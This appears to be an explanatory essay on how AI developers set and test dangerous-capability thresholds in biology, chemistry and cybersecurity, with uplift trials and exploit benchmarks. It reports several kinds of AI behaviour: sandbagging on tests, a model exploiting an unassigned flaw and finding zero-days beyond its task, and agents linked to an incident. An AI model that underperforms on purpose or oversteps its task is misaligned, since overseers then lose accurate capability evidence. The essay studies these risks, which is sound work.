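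For AI self-improvement, OpenAI uses a later baseline, comparing a model's effect on its researchers with how they worked in 2024. Its cybersecurity thresholds, as Anterola and colleagues point out, have no stated baseline. They describe what the model can do, whereas Google's cyber threshold depends on whether the model's help would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google's. Google's threshold is closer to what people care about, while OpenAI's is easier to test because a tester can observe a model breaking into a network but can't observe how much harm it would add in the world.

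### What the levels mean

OpenAI rates a model High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. It requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones. OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because it was not using them in its work.

In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice enough help to make a known weapon. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or if it can carry out the whole process of making one without human involvement when connected to the right equipment. A model could therefore become much better at helping novices without reaching Critical.

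Google's Critical Capability Levels mark the point where a model without mitigations could raise the risk of severe harm, and its Tracked Capability Levels are set lower. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both levels describe a model that helps people with low to medium resources, but they differ in how much harm would follow.

Google and OpenAI both use the label "Critical," but for different levels of harm. Anterola and colleagues judge that Google's Critical level in cybersecurity describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's High. They found no Google equivalent of OpenAI's Critical in either cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity therefore has no counterpart on Google's scale.

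| Level | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | A large increase in an existing danger | A novice can make a known biological or chemical weapon |
| OpenAI Critical | A new kind of threat without precedent | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new agent |
| Google Tracked | Heightened risk of significant harm | People with modest resources get help that could lead to a significant attack |
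| Google Critical | Heightened risk of severe harm | The same people get help that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Shanghai yellow line | Early warning | A concrete scenario that could lead to an intolerable outcome |
| Shanghai red line | Intolerable outcome | Development or release has to stop |

Some thresholds describe events that a developer can confirm only afterwards. One of OpenAI's two criteria for its Critical level of self-improvement is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, kept up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist.

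Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a method that the lab published with Concordia AI. The method examines combinations of deployment environment (where the model runs and what it can reach), threat source (whoever or whatever would cause the harm, possibly the model itself) and enabling capability. The lab uses these combinations to work out which outcomes are intolerable (red lines) and which concrete scenarios could lead to them (yellow lines).

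This method is attractive because it never counts a capability on its own, but it needs a detailed threat model to work. In its 2025 assessment, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risk. It had scored what the models knew but hadn't worked out who could use their answers, or for what, and it said it would need more detailed threat modelling to claim anything further.

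### A chain of five steps

Some simple arithmetic shows why the obstacles matter so much. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose an attack takes five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and that the steps are independent, so that passing one makes passing the next no more likely. The attacker has to pass all five:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03, or about 3%.

If a model raises the chance of success at one step to 90%, the attacker's overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If it raises the chance at all five steps to 90%, the overall chance is about 59%.

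Help with one step nearly doubles the attacker's chances. Help with all five multiplies them by about 19, even though no single step becomes more than 1.8 times as likely to succeed. This is a good reason to worry more about a general-purpose model than a specialised tool of the same quality.

Suppose that one of the five steps succeeds only 1% of the time, perhaps because it requires a material that is very hard to get. If the other four each succeed 50% of the time, the attack succeeds about 0.06% of the time. If a model raises those four to 90% but can't help with the material, the figure rises to about 0.66%. That is roughly a tenfold uplift, but the attack would still fail more than 99 times in 100. Anterola and colleagues make a similar point about biological weapons, where a model might help enormously with information and still leave the physical steps very hard.

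The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that the steps are independent. Suppose half of all groups are skilled enough to pass every step and the other half fail every step. Each step on its own still has a 50% success rate, but half of all attacks succeed, not the 3% that independence would imply. Analysts can avoid this mistake by estimating the chance of passing each step only among attackers who have passed the earlier ones. Both Anterola's and Murray's teams set up their calculations this way.

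A simple chain also assumes only one way to complete each step. If a burglar can try a door and a window, and each is independently unlocked half the time, he gets in 75% of the time. Weapon makers may likewise have several ways to obtain a pathogen, and a calculation that allows for only one of them understates the danger.

### From a chance of success to expected harm

An attack that rarely succeeds can still be the worst danger on the list if each success is terrible. Expected harm takes this into account:

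expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose the attack in this illustration is attempted 20 times a year and each success does $50 million of damage. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of success, expected harm is about $31 million a year. Raising one step to 90% increases this to about $56 million, and raising all five increases it to about $590 million. If the easier attack also attracted twice as many attackers, the figure would be nearly $1.2 billion. Uplift can therefore come from more attacks or richer targets as well as from a higher chance of success.

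Anterola and colleagues add a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. It equals 1 for a service open to the public, is lower for vetted users, and can be higher for downloadable weights. The idea is sensible, but they chose the values for illustration, and nobody has yet measured them.

Murray and colleagues filled in the basic formula with researched numbers for their ransomware gang. They started from about 700 criminal affiliates, the groups that carry out attacks with rented ransomware. They assumed that 200 were ten-person gangs, 80 of those went after firms of the right size, 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and about 10 of the 32 got in through software flaws. They estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. For the 10 gangs, this comes to about $102 million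 a year without much help from AI.

All of these inputs are uncertain. The number of gangs could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40, and the number of attempts from 75 to 500.

Estimating the effect of AI was even harder. Nine security experts each judged how the numbers would change if the gang had an AI that could solve particular test tasks, then discussed their answers and revised them. This took so much work that the researchers did it for only one of their nine attack scenarios. For all nine scenarios, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer drew random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them together, repeating this 100,000 times.

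With the best AI of autumn 2025, the simulated experts' answers for the ransomware gang implied annual losses of between about $9 million and $1.75 billion, a roughly 200-fold range that excludes the most extreme 5% at each end. For an AI that could solve all the tasks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The most likely figure for 2025, about $103 million, is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, while the $102 million baseline is a simple product. The two are therefore not comparable, and their closeness does not show that AI made no difference.

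The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. But they were not always careful. One was shown a baseline figure and gave an estimate only a third as high, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that experts can also put too much weight on a recent, highly publicised failure.

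Oddly, the simulated experts in the espionage scenario concluded that the AI of 2025 would reduce the harm, partly because they thought it would hinder skilled spies and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. The model also assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, and it left out any use of AI by defenders. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, which seems wise.

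In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that capability thresholds measure only the source of a risk, so a developer that relies on them can't tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk. US aviation rules, by contrast, require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI is far from having a comparable standard, and in biology Anterola and colleagues thought the evidence was too limited to give any number.

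A bad numerical estimate can be more useful than a vague word. If someone predicts that losses will rise tenfold and they don't, everyone can see that the prediction was wrong, but a claim that an AI model provides "significant" help is hard to refute. Two experts who compare their numbers can also find that they agree about how good the AI is but disagree about how many criminals would use it. For now, I would trust quantitative risk models to show where experts disagree, but not to decide whether a product should launch.

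### Measuring what a model can do

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that indicates the model may have reached a given level. If the score were chosen after the test, a team eager to launch could find a reason to dismiss any result. Google sets its "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical levels, so that a model doesn't cross a Critical level unnoticed between assessments.

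At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that a closer study is needed. Such a study might involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, tests by an outside organisation, or work in a real laboratory.

The most direct evidence comes from an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. These studies are expensive, and some are practically impossible. As Murray and colleagues note, nobody can run a realistic one on elite state hackers spying on real targets. Uplift studies also cover only existing models. Automated tests are much cheaper and easy to repeat, so it makes sense to run them on every model and save uplift studies for doubtful cases.

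Testing a version of the model that almost never refuses is one part of elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. OpenAI tries to match what the attacker in its threat model could achieve, so it uses the model's most capable settings and the best available scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If OpenAI planned to release the weights, it might also train the model further, since an attacker could do the same.

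Google's tests generally have to err on the side of caution, because outsiders may work much harder than Google to draw out a dangerous ability. Google makes an exception for the risk of speeding up AI research. It doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into this than it does itself, so it can also look at how much its own research has accelerated.

### Why a result is a lower bound

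OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Completing a task shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools, a different prompt or more computing power.

More computing power alone can greatly improve a model's test results. Anterola and colleagues cite a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. When testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), results improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes the attack on the smaller budget might finish it on a larger one, so a threshold based on such a test means little unless it specifies the budget.

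Test results are also less certain when a model makes only a few attempts. If it succeeds in 2 tries out of 10, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If it fails all 10, the true rate could still be as high as about 31%, which would be more than enough for a criminal who can try hundreds of times.

The lower bound applies to a model's ability, not to the harm it would cause. A model can do better in a test than in a real attack, because a simulated network may lack the alert security staff who would catch an intruder.

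### Deliberate underperformance and saturated tests

All of this assumes that a model performs as well as it can when tested. If it might be underperforming on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging, a low score no longer offers much reassurance, though a high score is still good evidence that the model is capable.

If a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, OpenAI says it would either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or use a conservative upper bound based on results where the model was not sandbagging. Suppose a model solved 80% of ordinary biology problems but only 30% of equally hard ones that were obviously about weapons. A cautious developer would assume that its real ability on the weapons problems was nearer 80%. The developer might then put expensive safeguards on a model that didn't need them, but for a harm as grave as a pandemic, that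 is better than underestimating the model.

A test can also become too easy. When the best models get nearly everything right, researchers call the test saturated. It can no longer distinguish a model that has just reached a threshold from one far beyond it. This can happen quickly. In late 2025, Murray and colleagues put the best performance on Cybench at 55% of tasks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put it at about 93%, so they excluded the test from their proposal.

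The meaning of a near-perfect score depends on how closely the test matched the real obstacle. If the match was close, the obstacle is probably gone and the model has reached the threshold. If the test was easier than the real task, the developer can't use it to rule out the threshold and needs a harder test. That test may also soon become too easy. Anterola and colleagues preferred the 32-step network attack, but one model had already completed it in six of ten tries.

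Developers can also test models on real software, as OpenAI did when it had Astra attack a hardened browser. Such a test has no fixed set of answers for a model to exhaust, and a success is much more convincing than a solved puzzle. But a success also gives the developer a working attack on software that people use, and the developer has to keep that attack secret until the maintainers have fixed the flaw.

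## How is biological and chemical risk assessed?

OpenAI could test Astra's hacking on a real browser, but no developer can ask volunteers to make a real biological weapon. The evidence therefore comes from substitutes such as quizzes, written plans and harmless laboratory work, and the hard part is judging how much these results reveal about the real task.

### The novice and the expert

Developers mostly plan for two kinds of attacker: a novice who wants to make a weapon that already exists, and a team of experts trying to make a new one. OpenAI's High and Critical levels in biology roughly follow this division, as do Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

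Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) describes the CB-1 attacker as someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Hardly any of the millions of people with this background could make a dangerous pathogen, and even fewer would want to, but a model that could teach them how would greatly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack.

The CB-2 attacker Anthropic has in mind is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, but without any of the few hundred people in the world who could lead the work. The harm would be greater, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

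These attackers need different things from a model, so a developer can learn little about one from a test designed for the other. A novice needs patient explanation and help noticing mistakes, while an expert team needs good ideas and sound judgement about which to pursue, and would learn nothing from an explanation of basic lab technique.

Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups gain little from AI when making known weapons, because they could make them anyway. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, disputes this, arguing that making a task much easier still matters. The objection has merit, since a group that could finish a weapon in five years might never start, but might try if it took six months.

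The August report also estimates the risk from the CB-2 pathway, and Mowshowitz sets out its rough figures. Each potential attacker has a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, and each attempt has a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. If an attempt succeeds, there is a 5–20% chance per decade that someone uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each attacker. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such attackers. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. The top of the overall range is 400 times the bottom, so the estimates are very uncertain.

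For its tests, OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A model might be excellent at helping with one stage but leave the attacker unable to complete the next.

### Tests of the model alone

Answers to knowledge questions are the easiest evidence to gather. A tester can put thousands of multiple-choice questions about biology to a model in an afternoon and repeat the test for every new version. A poor score is fairly reassuring if it reflects the model's full ability, since the model can't give users information it lacks. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because most of the answers are also in textbooks, and a textbook alone is rarely enough to make someone a virologist.

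Troubleshooting tests are closer to what a novice would need. The tester describes a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, and the model has to work out why. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading models were already beating experts on such tests by 2025. Scores have kept rising. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an OpenAI model with its biological content filters switched off, and the model set records on three benchmarks (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

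A high score on these tests can show that a model has useful advice to give, but not that a novice could get it out. Experts write the questions, so someone has already noticed the problem and described it in the right words, whereas a beginner may not realise that anything has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues add that beginners may be unable to recognise a bad answer or think of the follow-up question that would expose it.

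Agentic tests avoid part of this problem because the model does the work itself, using software tools over many steps. In assessing Mythos 5, Anthropic used long virology tasks and checked whether the model could get past DNA order screening. For the expert threat model, Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on an RNA sequence design task and compared the model with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Results like these indicate how much of the thinking an attacker could hand over to a model, but someone would still have to make each design in a laboratory and test whether it worked.

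### Trials with people

Uplift studies test the person and the model together. If people ask the wrong questions or believe wrong answers, their scores suffer accordingly.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested two groups of biology novices. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy spent two months on written and multiple-choice tasks. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and knew some Python, attempted coding and agentic tasks, usually one each. The tasks came from eight existing benchmarks that developers normally give to a model alone, so the researchers could study how people with AI performed on them. However, one very diligent person can shift the average in a group of ten, and every task was done on a screen rather than in a lab.

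Anthropic ran a smaller trial on chemical weapons while assessing Mythos 5. Ten chemists with doctorates worked independently, seven with an early helpful-only version of the model and three with only the internet, and outside experts graded their work. Anthropic reports that the model gave its users significant uplift over the internet-only group, with the overall benefit clustering around "moderate". With only three people in the comparison group, one weak chemist could account for much of the difference.

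The plans were plausible on paper, but Anthropic judged that an attacker would still face problems of physics and scale that the model couldn't solve. The model also made arithmetic errors and gave invented figures as confidently as ones it had looked up. The only way to tell them apart was to work them out again. A trained chemist might do that but a novice probably couldn't, which is one reason to doubt that what helps experts would also help beginners.

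Anthropic got its strongest sign of CB-2 ability from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. All six pairs used Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

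Anthropic concluded that access to the model seemed to have removed the specialists' advantage. That would be important because CB-2 describes replacing a scarce specialist. But no pair worked without the model, so nobody knows how large the advantage would otherwise have been. If all six pairs had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's reading, but a couple of gifted generalists could also have produced it.

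### A trial in a laboratory

Unlike these people, participants in a trial by Hong and colleagues had to carry out their plans. The researchers, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

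The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours at the start, in how to use language models. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a stock list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group the samples came from.

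The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed all three, as did four of the 77 in the AI group.

AI made no visible difference, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed one. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

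Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps within the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. If help of that size applied independently to each step of a five-step attack, it would multiply the attacker's chances nearly sixfold. There was no sign of such compounding in the trial, where the estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.3,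 perhaps because the same few capable people tended to pass all of them.

The participants' experience also suggests that AI's help was limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. As the weeks passed, the people with AI thought less of its help, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

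The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. The Forum had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance, which made the result hard to bias.

### Are skill and materials the real obstacles?

Sceptics argue that developers overstate the biological risk because knowledge was never the main barrier. Scientists learn laboratory work by working alongside people who can already do it, and much of what they learn is tacit, meaning they couldn't fully write it down. An attacker also needs equipment and materials, and a chatbot can't supply these or do the laboratory work. One step that almost always fails can defeat the whole attack, as with the scarce material in the earlier five-step example.

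The laboratory trial supports part of this argument. Models that beat experts on benchmarks did not help noticeably more novices complete the core tasks. Before the trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete them, but about 5% did, so people who know the benchmark scores evidently overestimate how much the models help novices.

The detailed results give the sceptics less support. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which was supposed to depend on tacit skills such as keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. The AI users struggled more with assembling DNA, where the trouble seems to have been largely intellectual. They submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended wrong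 materials, they asked for the right ones at about the same rate. A better model could correct those mistakes without users gaining any manual skill, and models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they count on a lack of tacit knowledge to stop attackers. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and making an explosive is different from making a virus. Still, a barrier that stops most people isn't good enough if a single success could kill thousands. In the laboratory trial, nine novices got past this barrier in eight weeks, five of them without AI.

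The argument about materials has held up better, mainly because the trial didn't test it. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, didn't make them obtain supplies, and never asked them to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real novice would have to do all of that alone and without attracting attention, which is a good reason to think the trial overstates what a lone amateur could achieve. It is much less reassuring about the CB-2 team, which could buy a laboratory.

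The sceptics' case is therefore strong for novices using the AI of mid-2025 but much weaker for anyone else. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate, partly because people may learn to use the models better and partly because developers may connect models to tools that automate laboratory work.

### Ratings made as a precaution

Developers acted before this evidence existed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company calling this step "precautionary and provisional".

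OpenAI did much the same on July 17, 2025, while Hong's participants were still working in the laboratory. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards that go with that rating, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The weak laboratory results don't make these decisions wrong, since underestimating a model could do far more harm than overprotecting it. But a developer that acts on a suspicion should say so, as both companies did.

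A precautionary rating can come to look like a measurement over time. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training for the life sciences, OpenAI states that the test results met its threshold for High and fell below Critical, which is firmer language than it used for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI built the model to outperform GPT-5.5 at beneficial work such as medicinal chemistry and help with laboratory procedures, and it is hard to improve a model at such work without also making it more useful to an attacker.

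Anthropic has stayed closer to its original position. As with Claude Opus 4.7, it was unsure whether Mythos 5 passed CB-1, but it treated the model as if it had because it judged that the model could save even experts substantial time. It did the same with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Since Anthropic now treats one model after another this way, CB-1 does little to distinguish a new model from the last, and the assessment of its most capable models depends more on CB-2.

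### Anthropic's new threshold for novel weapons

CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help" certain attackers to develop new weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would probably revise this wording, and it did so on May 26 in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model now reaches the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to making such weapons. Some accounts misdate the change to August, when the company's risk report discussed both wordings.

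Under Anthropic's current policy, a model substitutes for a world-leading specialist if it enables a well-resourced team to complete the whole process, from designing the weapon to deploying it, when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit such a specialist. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model that did part of the specialist's job, however well, would not reach the threshold if the team still needed the specialist for the rest.

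Anthropic says the revision is meant "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a fair case for it, because almost any capable model helps scientists significantly, so the company could no longer use the old wording to judge when something important had changed. Under the new wording, it assesses whether the model removes a particular barrier.

Mythos 5 was an early test of the new threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The company thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of making a new biological weapon, and might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. A model with these abilities would probably have crossed a threshold of significant help.

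The August report similarly concluded that Anthropic's models more generally may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about looking only at that one. If a government's weapons programme already employs the specialist it needs, a model that let it test twice as many ideas would add to the danger without replacing anyone. The same is true if a team is held up by one narrow technical problem that a model might solve in a single conversation.

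Mowshowitz also objects that if a company rewrites a threshold when its models reach it, outsiders learn to expect the same next time. He accepts that rules can sometimes become more lenient, but thinks changing them in response to a pending event should require much stronger grounds. He considers Anthropic's decisions about what to release generally sensible, and says he now takes such documents seriously but not literally.

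The new threshold is also difficult to test. The crop exercise came closest, since it compared generalists with the kind of specialist a model would have to replace, and the generalists did better. Anthropic still decided against CB-2 because it found Mythos 5 weak at open-ended thinking and at recovering from critical errors. That may well be right, because a 16-hour planning exercise can't show how people would recover from an experiment that fails in the third month. But the decision then depends on how a few experts interpret what they saw, and no score was fixed in advance that would have required a different decision.

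The change of wording probably made little difference to the release of Mythos 5, because Anthropic restricted access to the model's most advanced biological abilities even though it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic could have kept the old threshold and added the new one above it, so that readers of the policy could see that its models had passed one level of danger and were approaching another.

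## How is cyber risk assessed?

A developer can test a model by letting it carry out a complete computer attack and seeing whether it works. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so the tester can use the same software that a criminal would attack. This makes hacking ability easier to measure than biological capabilities. It also makes the risk harder to bound, because an attacker needs no laboratory or scarce material and can run many copies of a working method at once.

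Attack and defence also require largely the same skills. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and often have to break in to show that it matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using frontier models to hunt for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Some people work on both sides. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on attackers who used its Claude models, describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies he had robbed. A developer that trained its model to refuse all such work would therefore deprive defenders of its help too. OpenAI accepts some of this loss with Astra, whose limits will block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit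 access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

A developer cannot contain cyber risk for long by restricting its own model. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Developers have one advantage in assessing cyber risk. Attackers already use AI for hacking and leave traces, so developers can compare their threat models with what criminals and spies actually do.

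### High and Critical in plain words

An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system has extra layers of protection, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through them.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity by removing bottlenecks that limit the volume of attacks. OpenAI has treated some of its models as High since February 2026.

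A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity and turn them into working exploits, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new way of attacking a hardened target and carry out the attack from start to finish. A gang that uses a model to rob 500 small firms instead of 50 would illustrate High, while an untrained person who gets a model to break into a bank's payment system just by asking would illustrate Critical.

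OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains Astra's rating in words close to those of the first condition. That condition gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened".

### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal test results and expert opinion. On September 1, it concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI needed much better evidence for this conclusion than for its earlier statement, which only expressed doubt.

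OpenAI used to test for the High level with a public benchmark and its own capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden string. It has retired both as saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to be useful. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for a successor that November, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models*.

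One replacement was ExploitBench, which contains 41 already repaired flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw, and the repair, and must build an exploit. A grader checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and full marks if any of them reaches the last milestone. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

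Allowing five attempts is realistic, since a criminal can also try repeatedly, but a perfect score doesn't mean that every attempt succeeded. The model also starts with a description of the flaw, so the test provides little evidence about whether it could have found one itself. The flaws were old enough for Astra to have read about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in. OpenAI thinks knowledge from training may have inflated the result.

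So OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws in the same engine that became public only after Astra's training data ended, which means Astra could not have memorized them. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor that OpenAI had rated High, and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its attacks, although its task was only to exploit the flaws OpenAI supplied. These two finds are better evidence that Astra can discover flaws than its score is. But 20 flaws in one piece of software are a narrow sample, and the results reflect the access that vetted security users get, which is less restricted than the ordinary product.

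ExploitGym covers more kinds of software than ExploitBench, with 869 known flaws, including 186 in the core of the Linux operating system. It is also stricter, because the model has to retrieve a secret from the target and a second AI has to confirm that the model used the intended flaw. Astra would have received no credit for the trick it used in ExploitBench. Astra again did better than Sol. OpenAI now runs ExploitGym offline, which is prudent because agents were working on it when they caused the Hugging Face incident.

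All these tests use prepared problems, whereas the Critical threshold concerns real products and no human help. OpenAI's own security experts therefore tested Astra in a laboratory on two hardened targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had a goal, the products' source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents.

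Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to go from an ordinary user's account on the operating system to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

OpenAI bases its finding mostly on these two results, which have limits. The first browser success would have been overrated if experts hadn't checked it. The operating-system attack only helps someone who already has an account on the machine. One browser and one operating system are also a small sample for a claim about "many" systems. OpenAI has withheld the products' names and settings to protect systems that haven't been fixed, so outsiders can't judge how well protected the targets were.

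Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models, ran Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 tasks on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found zero-days in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. But the browser attack worked with the sandbox, a compartment that confines whatever a web page runs, switched off. Astra solved none of the hardest tasks, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

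The table compares the two models on Irregular's tests and on two that OpenAI ran itself.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Reach a security goal on a real product | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
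| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a long attack, recovering from failures | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | Perform short tasks in evasion | 51% | 52% |

OpenAI found that the model succeeded against hardened products, while Irregular found no success against fully hardened ones. They may define "hardened" differently, or Irregular may have given the model less time or fewer helpers. Irregular's result doesn't refute OpenAI's, because a failure is weaker evidence about ability than a success, but it does cast doubt on OpenAI's use of the word "many". Astra solved 39% of the tasks that Irregular had labelled Hard but only 30% of those labelled Medium, which suggests that people are not very good at predicting which tasks will be difficult for such a model.

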